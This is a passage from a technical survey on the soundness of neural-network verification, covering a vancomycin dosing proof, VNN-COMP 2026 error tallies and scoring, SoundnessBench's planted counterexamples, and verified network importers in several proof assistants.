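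These are good reasons to keep millions of weights out of a proof assistant, but weaker reasons to leave the export unproved, since the export code is under 1,000 lines of Haskell per prover and doesn't use the weights. The Agda soundness proof that Daggitt and colleagues reported in 2025 doesn't cover the export. A small language makes subtle differences in meaning less likely, but it doesn't prevent cruder errors such as missing brackets.

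The choice of prover also matters. Agda's standard library has no established definition of the real numbers, so Vehicle exports them as fractions. This works for ReLU networks but not for functions such as tanh, which can turn a fraction into an irrational number. The dosing device needed a prover with better libraries for real analysis, and moving to one takes much less work than adding real analysis to Agda.

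### A device that must not overdose

The device gives a patient repeated doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. Its network takes the drug's current concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns a dose. The requirement Φ is that the concentration never exceeds a limit, C_safe.

Time is continuous here. A dose D contributes the following concentration after time t:

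C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

V is the blood volume, and kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. Each dose's contribution rises to a peak at t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. The model sums these contributions.

The network property ψ is that the current concentration plus the peak of the new dose is at most C_safe. The proof also requires doses to be at least t* apart. All earlier doses are then past their peaks when the next one arrives, so their total can only fall from then on. The new dose adds at most its own peak, so ψ keeps the sum at or below C_safe. Induction extends this to any number of doses. The Rocq proof takes about 1,200 lines and relies heavily on existing libraries for lemmas about derivatives, limits and exponentials.

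ψ only prevents overdoses. A network that always gave a dose of 0.0005 would satisfy every exported property without treating anybody.

The printed theorem's model of the patient also has a gap. The starting concentration affects the first dose, but the total includes only the doses the device has given. If a patient starts at 20, the model no longer includes that 20 by the second dose. With the parameters in the exported file, almost none of it would be left by then, but a patient who eliminates the drug slowly could still have a substantial amount. Neither Marabou nor Rocq can detect this gap, because the theorem is true of the model.

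### Fractions in place of exponentials

The exported file sets kₐ to 4.5, kₑ to 3.5, V to 10, C_safe to 30 and the time between doses to 2. The peak is at t* ≈ 0.25, where the two exponentials are about 0.41495 and 0.32274. Both are irrational, so the specification uses fractions to bound the first between 0.4149 and 0.4150 and the second between 0.3227 and 0.3228.

The peak depends on the difference between the exponentials, so the safe choice is the largest possible difference, 0.4150 − 0.3227 = 0.0923. A dose D then raises the concentration by at most 0.45 × 0.0923 × D, or about 0.0415D. If kₐ is smaller than kₑ, the signs reverse, and the specification correctly uses the opposite bounds.

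The team used CoqInterval, a Rocq library for numerical bounds, to prove that the exponentials lie between these fractions. A mistyped fraction would make that proof fail. Rocq also has to handle the condition on the time between doses, because t* is irrational too.

Wrong patient data is harder to catch. The verification command printed in the paper uses kₐ = 3.5 and kₑ = 4.5, but the exported file has these two values swapped. The peak is proportional to kₐ here, so if a network verified with the command's values treated a patient with the file's rates, a dose that should peak at 30 could reach 30 × 4.5/3.5 ≈ 38.6. Vehicle saves the parameters in the cache, so the two sets of values probably come from different runs.

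### One strict inequality too many

Marabou checked a slightly different property from the one in the readable specification. To prove that the concentration is at most 30, the verifier has to search for a case where it is *greater* than 30, but Marabou doesn't support strict inequalities. Searching for "at least 30" instead would produce a false alarm when a patient's concentration is exactly 30 and the patient correctly receives no drug.

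A comment in source code hosted by Frama-C describes another workaround, replacing "greater than c" with "at least c + ε" for a small ε. This would avoid the false alarm, but the query would miss any violation smaller than ε, so an "unsatisfiable" answer would no longer prove the property.

The car doesn't have this problem. Its limits in ψ are strict, so their negations are not, as the queries in Daggitt (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, show. For the dosing device, Daggitt and colleagues changed the property:

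| Current concentration | Readable specification | Exported file |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29.7 | concentration plus peak ≤ 30 | concentration plus peak < 30 |
| 29.7 to 30 | concentration plus peak ≤ 30 | dose < 0.001 |
| 0 to 30 | dose ≥ 0 | dose > 0 |

Rocq must check that the changed property is still strong enough. The safety theorem requires the concentration plus the new peak to be at most 30 for every concentration from 0 to 30. The readable specification guarantees this, since it forces the dose to be zero when the concentration is exactly 30. The exported file requires a positive dose at 30, which pushes the total above 30. The axioms as printed therefore contradict the condition they are supposed to establish.

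The excess is at most 0.0415 × 0.001, or about 0.00004, which has no medical significance. But in Rocq it still makes the theorem's condition impossible to derive from the printed axioms. The authors write that the properties in the specification file suffice, which is true of the readable version.

The theorem's conclusion may still hold for this network by a different argument. With these parameters, the device's own doses have almost disappeared after 2 time units, leaving a concentration below 0.3 when the next dose is due. A simpler repair would be to have the surrounding software give no dose above a concentration of 29.7. The exported property is strong enough below that level, and above it the concentration can only fall.

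## VNN-COMP 2026 and SoundnessBench: which errors testing finds

Vehicle's exports give a proof assistant Marabou's verdict but no way to check it, so false verdicts have to be caught elsewhere, most likely at VNN-COMP, the annual competition in which rival verifiers answer the same queries. The competition tests the second link of the chain, from the query to the verifier's constraints. In principle, every tool gets the same network and query files, so if two tools disagree, at least one of them made an error after reading the files.

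### Ten points or minus 150

The 2026 competition had 13 verifiers and 3,373 instances in its regular track, each consisting of a network, a query and a time limit. Under the rules that Ladner and colleagues describe, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time carries no penalty.

With these numbers, guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time. But the organisers usually don't know the right answer, so a false proof loses 150 points only if another participant finds a valid counterexample. Otherwise it gains 10.

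The entrant SobolBox answers "unsatisfiable" without proving that no input breaks the property. It samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs near the most promising samples, and gives this answer if none of the extremes it finds breaks the property. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound" because the search may miss an input that does. The competition accepted 204 of them in 2026, and SobolBox tied for first place on two benchmarks. Most of the answers were probably right, since other verifiers proved many of the same properties.

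### Who was wrong in 2026

Five tools had no incorrect results in the regular track: Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright. Vibecheck came second overall with 3,108 correct answers, although its developers had Claude Code write it in two months. The other eight did less well:

| Tool | Correct | Incorrect | Where | Incorrect in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 in safeNLP | did not enter |
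| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 | 5 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | safeNLP 54, malware 2, ACAS Xu 1, control certificates 1 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | SAT ReLU | did not enter |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | distribution shift 7, ACAS Xu 3 | did not enter |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | image generation | 55 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | SAT ReLU | 2 |
| α-β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | SoundnessBench | 0 |

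These counts include both false proofs, which could put an unsafe network into service, and false alarms, in which a tool reports a violation without a valid counterexample, because both get the penalty. ACT's three errors on ACAS Xu were false alarms, since other verifiers proved all three properties. For most of the other errors, the type can't be identified from the published totals.

Only Agate's developer names a cause, the late bug in the code that processes counterexamples. The results fit this explanation because the competition accepted 254 of Agate's proofs but none of its counterexamples. Nobody attributes any of the other errors to parsing, operators or rounding.

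*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2025 figures. Excluding SobolBox and Agate, the number of incorrect results rose from 7 to 178, and 140 of the 178 came from NeuralSAT and nnenum on safeNLP, a set of sentence classifiers. Both competition reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code. If the listing is right, the cause lies in something around the code, such as the query files, the scripts or the check on counterexamples, rather than in new bugs in the code itself.

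### A perfect score on vision transformers

ACT came tenth overall but won the benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, by reporting proofs for all 200 instances. The overall winner, α-β-CROWN, reported 123. On a benchmark of more conventional image classifiers, ACT proved 35 properties and α-β-CROWN proved 127.

Nobody has shown that any of ACT's 200 proofs is wrong. But the benchmark's creators had removed most instances for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining instances may not reveal unsound verifiers. Marabou's unsound results in 2023, when it claimed to solve every instance, were also on vision transformers, so it would be sensible to treat ACT's result as open until someone repeats it on transformers with known counterexamples.

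The same team takes more care with its CIFAR100 image benchmark, where it kept some instances with counterexamples, around 18% of the total, to expose false proofs.

### When both answers count as right

Rounding makes counterexamples harder to check. In 2025 the organisers found that the same input could break a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the same runs twice, once exactly and once allowing an error of one millionth.

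Under the looser rule, the number of incorrect results rose from 62 to 495 because 433 claimed proofs were overturned. SobolBox had produced 382 of these, and CORA, NNV, NeuralSAT and PyRAT had produced the other 51.

Allowing a tolerance on the inputs changes the property being checked. For example, the one-weight network y = ReLU(2x) never outputs more than 0.4 when x is between 0.1 and 0.2, and a verifier can prove this. But if inputs may fall outside their bounds by up to one millionth, x = 0.2000005 is allowed and gives y = 0.400001. One tool can then correctly prove the original property while another finds a counterexample to it that is accepted.

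The 2026 rules give no tolerance on inputs. The organisers run each submitted input through ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 and sort the results into three classes:

| Input | Output | Points | Overturns other tools' proofs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| meets every constraint | meets every constraint | 10 | yes |
| meets every constraint | misses by at most 0.0001 | 10 | no |
| breaks a constraint, or the output misses by more | – | −150 | no |

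In the example, x = 0.2000005 now fails. Since x = 0.2 gives y = 0.4, which is within 0.0001 of 0.4 but not above it, it falls into the middle class. Two tools that give opposite answers can therefore still earn 10 points each.

This seems to have happened on an adaptive cruise control benchmark with 50 instances. α-β-CROWN scored 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each scored 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one instance has both an accepted proof and an accepted counterexample, yet none of the three tools received a penalty. The counterexample was probably in the middle class.

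That is a fair way to score a competition, but an engineer should read such a result as a warning about rounding.

The reference environment isn't completely uniform either, because each team's counterexamples run on the processor of the machine that team chose. Given what happened in 2025, the same borderline input could conceivably be assigned to different classes for different teams.

### Two files for one property

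All 24 benchmarks in the regular track offered their queries in both VNN-LIB 1.0 and 2.0. Some tools fell back on the 1.0 file when necessary, and SobolBox reads only version 1.0, so different tools could answer the same instance from different files.

Ladner and colleagues report no check that the 1.0 and 2.0 files specify the same property. Suppose the 2.0 file accidentally has a narrower input range. A tool that reads it may find a proof, while a tool that reads the 1.0 file finds a counterexample outside the narrower range. One of them loses 150 points for a correct answer, and a complaint would probably reveal the mismatch. But if the property holds on both ranges, both tools earn points and nobody learns that they proved different things.

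Five tools received no penalties, which is therefore some evidence that the files mostly agree, but only where violations exist. Comparing the files directly would be much better and doesn't need the network. Both files are formulas about the same inputs and outputs, so a general solver such as cvc5 could look for values that satisfy one formula but not the other. Version 2.0's rounding rules would need separate treatment. Generating the older file automatically from the newer one would also work, but the converter would then become part of the trusted computing base.

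The organisers plan to use only version 2.0 next year, which will remove the problem. However, there will still be fewer tools whose results can be checked against each other on the new features. Four of the six benchmarks in the extended track existed only in version 2.0, and each of these had results from two to five tools.

### Networks with planted counterexamples

SoundnessBench doesn't depend on a participant finding a counterexample, because its authors build each network around counterexamples that they already know.

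Zhou and colleagues start with random inputs of 10, 25 or 75 numbers, each with a random label. The property is always that the label stays the same if every number moves by at most ε, which is 0.2 or 0.5. For half of the inputs, they choose a counterexample by moving every number up or down by 98% to 100% of ε, and they pick a wrong label for it. They then train the network towards two conflicting goals:

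- It should give the planted point the wrong label, but only by a small margin. A large margin would make the point easier for a search to find.
- It should give the right label everywhere else nearby. At each round, an attack program looks for inputs that fool the network, and training corrects them.

The training keeps the attacks from the last 300 rounds, because correcting only the latest attack undoes earlier corrections. In a test on four settings, keeping only the last 1 or 10 rounds produced no hidden counterexamples, while keeping 300 produced an average of 5.8 to 10 out of a possible 10.

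Finally, much stronger attacks search for the planted points, and the benchmark excludes every point they find. The final benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. It also includes 260 ordinary instances so that a developer can't assume every property is false.

Any proof of a property with a planted counterexample is false, and three well-known verifiers produced some:

| Verifier | Type of network | False proofs | Where the fault lay |
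|---|---|---|---|
| α-β-CROWN | average pooling | 10 of 20 | the shared library auto_LiRPA |
| NeuralSAT | average pooling | 10 of 20 | the same library |
| Marabou (2023 version) | tanh | 10 of 18 | unknown, possibly its use of the solver Gurobi |
| Marabou (2023 version) | vision transformer | 19 of 20 | unknown, possibly its use of the solver Gurobi |

In the first two rows, the tools split on neurons. When they split the input range instead, α-β-CROWN gave 7 false proofs and NeuralSAT gave 4.

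Average pooling replaces each small window of an image with its average, and the stride is the distance from one window to the next. The library auto_LiRPA, which calculates bounds for both tools, treated the stride as equal to the window's width. When the two differed, the library silently returned wrong bounds.

A row of four numbers a, b, c and d shows why the stride matters. With windows of width 2 and a stride of 2, the averages are (a + b)/2 and (c + d)/2. If each number can move by up to 0.1, the sum of the averages can move by up to 0.2. A stride of 1 adds a third average, (b + c)/2, and the sum can move by up to 0.3. A calculation that assumes a stride of 2 when the stride is actually 1 would miss a third of the possible movement.

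This error is a mistranslated operator, so it is in the second link. A certificate like Marabou's might not have caught it, because Marabou's checkers assume the initial bounds are correct. Comparing α-β-CROWN with NeuralSAT wouldn't have caught it either, because both had the same error. auto_LiRPA's developers have since fixed it using the test cases from SoundnessBench.

Verifiers in this field often share code or authors. SuperSimple also builds on auto_LiRPA, and the teams behind nnenum and NNV each entered a second tool in 2026. The results of the thirteen verifiers are therefore not all independent.

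The 2026 competition included a new version of SoundnessBench with two larger networks and 60 instances. The α-β-CROWN team proposed it, and their own verifier received a penalty on it. α-β-CROWN also found valid counterexamples for 45 instances, and Vibecheck found them for 39, so the new counterexamples were less well hidden from the best tools. Zhou and colleagues recommend retraining the networks whenever attacks improve. Alternatively, the organisers could score these instances against the known answers, an idea they list for future competitions, so that a planted counterexample would count even if no participant found it.

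### How large a bug has to be

A verifier that gives no false proofs on SoundnessBench may have proved very little, since a program that always answered "unknown" would pass the whole benchmark. PyRAT gave no false proofs for the average-pooling networks, but it also proved none of the ordinary instances for them.

Zhou and colleagues deliberately damaged α-β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to measure how sensitive the test is. In one experiment they shrank the input range and the bounds inside the network. Every planted point sits at 98% or more of the permitted distance, so shrinking the range by slightly more than 2% excludes it. Yet the first false proof appeared only after a reduction of 26% to 50%, depending on the network. With smaller reductions, the tools presumably ran out of time before finishing a false proof.

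In the other experiment, the damaged tools randomly discarded some of the cases they were supposed to examine. They gave no false proof until they were discarding 38% to 45% of the new cases in each round. A real bug that discarded one case in fifty would probably go unnoticed, although it could also invalidate a proof.

### Agreement on the wrong question

α-β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances in 2026, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. This is good evidence that they read the files correctly. It is no evidence that Property 3 covers the right encounters, because all three received the same one-sided heading bound.

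If a benchmark's author swapped a lower and an upper bound, every competent verifier would earn 10 points for a worthless proof, and the only sign of the error would be that the instance looked easy. SuperSimple's author entered the tool, which is deliberately basic, partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy. It would be worth checking whether any of those benchmarks are easy because any network would satisfy their specifications.

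Finding a wrong query requires an answer known independently of the query. The benchmark SAT ReLU has such answers because its author, Edoardo Manino, generated 100 logical formulas, half of them satisfiable, and turned each into a network and a query. Each network input represents "true" or "false" but may take any value from 0 to 1. A second output becomes positive when an input is neither 0 nor 1, and the query excludes those inputs by requiring that output to be at most 0. If the queries contained a contradiction, the verifiers would report all 100 instances as unsatisfiable, and the error would be detectable because 50 of the formulas are satisfiable.

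The same method could test a whole chain. An engineer could train a collision-avoidance network to give bad advice in one known encounter, described in feet and radians, and then use the usual scripts, exporter and verifier to check the requirement. An answer of "unsatisfiable" would mean there was an error somewhere in the chain, even if every verifier agreed and the certificate was valid. Such a test would catch swapped bounds, missing scaling and a forgotten negation.

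Testing with a planted encounter would catch a requirement that is too narrow only if the encounter lay in the part the requirement omits. With the published query for Property 3, a verifier could find a fault planted at a heading of ψ = 3.12 but would miss one planted at ψ = −3.12.

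## Translation inside the proof assistant: verified networks and verified encoders

Tests such as SoundnessBench can expose a bad translation, but passing them doesn't prove that a translation is right. Several groups have tried to get a proof by defining the network inside a proof assistant as a mathematical function. Anyone can read the definition, and every theorem about the network refers to it. This approach still requires importing the weights from a file into the proof assistant's logic.

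### Forty-six numbers in Isabelle

Brucker and Stell (2026), in *Formalizing Neural Networks*, added a command called `import_TensorFlow` to Isabelle/HOL. TensorFlow.js, the browser version of Google's machine-learning library, saves a network as a text file that describes the layers and a binary file that holds the weights. The command reads both files and defines the network as a constant in Isabelle's logic, with each weight as a fraction such as 6684626/10000000. It supports fully connected layers with 18 activation functions, including ReLU, but not convolutions.

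The importer is a program in ML, Isabelle's implementation language, and it comes without a correctness proof. In one of the entry's examples, a network called `compass`, a weight appears as −2.398796558380127 in the layer's settings but as −2.3987966 among the imported weights. The import seems to have rounded it to eight digits. The difference is only about 0.00000004, but the theorems are about the rounded network.

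Brucker and Stell guard against larger errors by also importing test inputs and the original network's predictions. For one example, they prove in Isabelle that the imported network agrees with the original on these inputs to within 0.000001. This would very likely catch a weight of 2 read as 20, but it is still a test because it covers only the inputs in the file.

Their other main example classifies lines in an image of four pixels. Isabelle reduces the whole network to a formula that depends on a single quantity,

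y = 2(x₃ + 2x₂ + 4x₁ + 8x₀),

where each x is the brightness of a pixel. The network gives one particular answer exactly when y is above 5 and at most 7, or above 23 and at most 25. One theorem is that it gives this answer whenever x₃ and x₂ are between 0.96 and 1 and the other two pixels are between 0 and 0.04. This is easy to confirm by hand, since y is then at least 2(0.96 + 1.92) = 5.76 and at most 2(3 + 0.16 + 0.32) = 6.96. If the pixels could vary by 0.05, y could reach 7.2 and the theorem would be false.

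This proof uses no verifier, query file or certificate, so a person only has to compare the theorem with the requirement. The trusted computing base contains the importer, Isabelle and, by default, a fast evaluation method that bypasses Isabelle's small kernel. The import command uses this method to save time when proving basic facts about each network, but the `safe` setting avoids it.

The drawback is that `compass` is small. It has nine inputs, three hidden neurons and four outputs, which makes 46 weights and biases, while a single ACAS Xu network has more than 13,000.

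### A network as a list of pieces

Aleksandrov and Völlinger (2023), in *Formalizing Piecewise Affine Activation Functions of Neural Networks in Coq*, went a step further and proved a translation correct. Their networks are sequences of layers in Rocq (then called Coq), with weights as matrices of real numbers. The types include the dimensions, so layers that don't fit together are rejected. The translation turns a network into a list of regions, each described by linear inequalities and paired with a linear formula for the output. For the one-weight network y = ReLU(2x), it works as follows:

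1. ReLU has two pieces. If z ≤ 0 the output is 0, and if −z ≤ 0 the output is z.
2. The layer before it computes z = 2x, so the translation substitutes 2x for z in both pieces.
3. The result is y = 0 where 2x ≤ 0, and y = 2x where −2x ≤ 0.

The two regions overlap at x = 0, and Rocq requires a proof that the formulas agree there. The main theorem is that the final list computes the same function as the original network. Each piece involves only linear arithmetic, which Rocq's built-in `lra` tactic can handle.

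This is a small verified encoder, but it can't be used on realistic networks as it stands. The paper's example network has two inputs and two ReLUs. To combine two layers, the encoder pairs every region of one with every region of the other, without discarding the empty combinations. Two ReLUs side by side give four pieces, and the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network would give 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Marabou avoids this by giving each neuron its own variable and splitting into cases only when necessary.

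The group also worked on the file reader, which in an earlier Coq model by Bagnall and Stewart was a Python script with no correctness guarantee. In 2023, Aleksandrov and Völlinger were developing a converter from ONNX, mostly written in Coq and with a verified core. That work led to a converter that *A Formally Verified Neural Network Converter for the Interactive Theorem Prover Coq* (Gummersbach, Völlinger and Aleksandrov, 2026) presents as the first formally verified network converter for any theorem prover.

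This is the closest thing yet to a verified ONNX importer. The paper claims only to narrow the gap between the network that runs and the network in the proof. That modesty is appropriate because ONNX has no official formal semantics, so a correctness theorem can only relate the Rocq network to an unofficial definition of ONNX. If part of the converter is still outside Rocq, most likely the code that decodes the file's bytes, that part must be trusted too.

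### Weights as data in Lean

Users can both run a network defined in Imandra and reason about it, but Daggitt and colleagues list the earlier Imandra work among the attempts that supported only three operators. As with the networks in Rocq and Isabelle, the prover has to process the particular network's weights.

Alternatively, one can prove once that a checking program is correct for every network, then run it on a particular network. The program reads the weights as ordinary data, so the prover never has to process them. The verified Marabou checker in Imandra already works this way, although it starts from the constraints instead of the network.

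*TorchLean* aims to do the same starting from the network. It represents a network as a graph of operators, including convolution and attention, each defined in Lean. The same graph can be interpreted over exact real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers or intervals. A tensor is a function from positions to numbers, so its definition has no row-first or column-first order to get wrong. The intended theorem is that if the checker accepts a certificate for a graph and a property, the function defined by the graph has that property.

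The developers tried the system on 30 queries about small networks that recognise handwritten digits:

| Method | Runs in | Properties proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| interval propagation | Lean | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| CROWN | Lean | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| CROWN with tuned bounds | Lean | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| α-CROWN | external program | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |

Interval propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron separately. It is simple but doesn't track how neurons are related. For x between 0 and 1, it bounds x − x between −1 and 1, although x − x is always 0. CROWN keeps bounds as linear formulas, so it can cancel such terms.

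The six results that the paper calls Lean-verified are not Lean theorems about the competition's files. A Python script first converts the ONNX and VNN-LIB files to a simpler format, and a mistake in that script could change the network, the query or both. The Lean program then computes with machine floating-point numbers, which Lean's kernel can't reason about. Of the methods in the table, the paper explicitly describes only interval propagation as proved sound, and that method solved nothing. The external program's 13 results become Lean results only if the Lean checker can replay them.

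Lean can also compute with a precise model of 32-bit arithmetic, but doing so is very slow. In an experiment on refining a small controller, a stage that took about 0.015 seconds in Python took about 1,212 seconds with this model, roughly 80,000 times as long.

### Are there still good reasons to keep the network outside?

Daggitt and colleagues give six reasons for not putting Vehicle and its networks inside a proof assistant. The newer work weakens some of them:

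| Reason | How it stands now |
|---|---|
| provers can't represent realistic networks | true if the weights are part of the logic, but a proved program can read them as data |
| provers have no support for training | Lean now has training loops and can exchange weights with PyTorch |
| generating queries for large inputs may be too slow | a proved program can be compiled and run outside the prover, but nobody seems to have tried this for large queries |
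| networks may end up on custom chips, which provers don't support | still true |
| work in one prover can't be reused in others | still true |
| machine-learning engineers won't want to work in a prover | probably true, but they could run a finished checker without opening one |

The first reason also rests on a slightly unfair comparison with PyTorch's much longer list of operators, since a verified importer doesn't need to support everything PyTorch can do. It can reject any file with an unsupported operator, and an ACAS Xu network needs little more than matrix multiplication, addition and ReLU.

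Theorems need to cover only the path from the two files to the final answer. Training and proof search can happen outside the proof assistant, because a sound check would catch mistakes in either.

There is a stronger case for keeping Vehicle's architecture for the rest of the system, because the proof about the car doesn't depend on the weights and remains valid after retraining. A verified checker could replace the cached verdict in this architecture.

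### A precedent from graph problems

*End-to-End Verification for Subgraph Solving* (Gocht, McCreesh and colleagues, 2024) presents a complete chain of this kind for different problems, such as deciding whether a small pattern graph occurs inside a larger target graph. Fast solvers for these problems are thousands of lines of optimised code. Some can emit proofs, but those proofs are about inequalities over 0-1 variables, and an encoder has to produce the inequalities from the graphs.

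Suppose the pattern is a triangle with corners 1, 2 and 3, and the target is a path a–b–c. The variable x(1,a) is 1 if corner 1 goes to a, and 0 otherwise. Each corner must go to exactly one point, no point may receive two corners, and neighbours must go to neighbours. The only neighbour of a is b, so if corner 1 goes to a, both other corners must go to b:

x(2,b) ≥ x(1,a) and x(3,b) ≥ x(1,a).

Adding these gives x(2,b) + x(3,b) ≥ 2·x(1,a). The left side is at most 1, because b has room for only one corner, so x(1,a) must be 0. The same argument rules out every other corner at a or c. All three corners would then have to go to b, which is impossible.

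Suppose the target is a triangle but the encoder drops the edge between a and c. The inequalities are the same as before, and so is the proof. An ordinary proof checker would accept the proof, but the answer would be wrong. A network importer that reads 2 as 20 causes the same kind of failure.

Gocht and colleagues removed the problem by writing both the encoder and the proof checker in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, and proving them correct in the proof assistant HOL4. The resulting program reads the graph files, builds the inequalities itself and checks the solver's proof against them. In words, the theorem for a negative answer is:

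*If the program reports that the pattern does not occur in the target, then the two input files describe graphs for which this is true.*

The theorem is about graphs, and the inequalities appear only inside its proof. The theorem also applies to the compiled machine code. Users still have to trust HOL4, the definitions of a graph and of the file format, and CakeML's model of the processor and operating system. They don't have to trust the solver or the separate tool that rewrites its proof into a simpler form, because the verified program should reject the proof if either makes a mistake.

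This takes extra time, because the solver has to write a proof, the intermediate tool has to rewrite it and the verified program has to check it. Gocht and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the method is feasible for a wide range of hard graph problems. They reused the same proof checker for other problems, such as finding the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, and needed only a new encoder with its own proof for each one.

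### What the same design needs for networks

The corresponding theorem for networks would be:

*If the program accepts a certificate for an ONNX file and a query file, then no input to the network in the first file satisfies the query in the second.*

The encoder is probably one of the easier parts to verify. For the one-weight network, the constraints are 2x − z = 0, y = ReLU(z), y − z − a = 0 and some bounds. The proof has to show that if some x satisfies the query, these constraints have a solution. Running the network on that x gives z = 2x and y = max(z, 0), and a is set to y − z. These values satisfy the equations by construction. For a larger network, the same argument works one node at a time. The calculated bounds on z need a separate proof that interval propagation is sound, and one already exists in Lean.

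In this design the certificate contains only the case splits and multipliers. The program builds the constraints itself from the two files and checks the certificate against them. If Marabou misread a weight, its multipliers would usually fail to produce a contradiction from these constraints, and the program would reject the certificate. If they still produced one, the proof would be valid despite the misreading. Because Marabou preprocesses the constraints, an untrusted tool would have to translate its proofs back to the original constraints, much like the one in the graph solver's chain.

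Most of the pieces exist in some form:

| Piece | Closest existing work | System | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| formal ONNX subset | SONNX operators and graph semantics | Why3 | many operators |
| ONNX importer | verified network converter | Rocq | a connection to certificates |
| query reader | definition of VNN-LIB 2.0 | Agda | a proved parser for the text file |
| encoder | translation into linear pieces | Rocq | a version with one variable per neuron |
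| initial bounds | interval propagation | Lean | a connection to certificates |
| certificate checker | checker for Marabou's proof trees | Imandra | a proof of the ReLU lemmas |
| compiler to machine code | CakeML | HOL4 | nothing specific to networks |

No certificate is tied to both the network file and the query file yet, because that would require the importer, query reader and encoder to work together. SONNX doesn't fill this gap either, since the documentation for the code behind *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* mentions no program that reads ONNX files.

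Proving that a query reader is sound has become much more realistic. In 2025, Cordeiro and colleagues could still say that proving the soundness of any tool that reads or generates VNN-LIB was impossible, but version 2.0 of the format removed that obstacle for queries.

The main practical problem, shown in the second-to-last column of the table, is that the pieces are spread over six systems, and a theorem from one can't be used directly in another. Someone would have to restate it, and could introduce an error like the missing brackets in Vehicle's Rocq export. Rebuilding everything in one system would be safer. Rocq is a reasonable candidate because it already has a converter, and the Imandra checker and the VNN-LIB definitions are small enough to port.

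Networks are also harder than graphs in some respects. Graph problems use whole numbers, whereas a deployed network rounds at almost every step, though a first version could follow VNN-LIB's `real` type and ignore rounding. The definitions that users have to trust would also be longer. A mathematician can check the definition of a graph in a minute, but the definition of an ONNX convolution has to cover padding, strides and several other options.

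Finally, "the pattern does not occur in the target" is already the statement a user cares about, but for ACAS Xu the theorem would be that no input with X[0] between −0.303532 and −0.298552, and the other inputs within their own bounds, gives "clear of conflict" the best score. Stating this in feet and radians would require one more proved encoder, for a specification language like Vehicle, whose Agda soundness proof would be a start.
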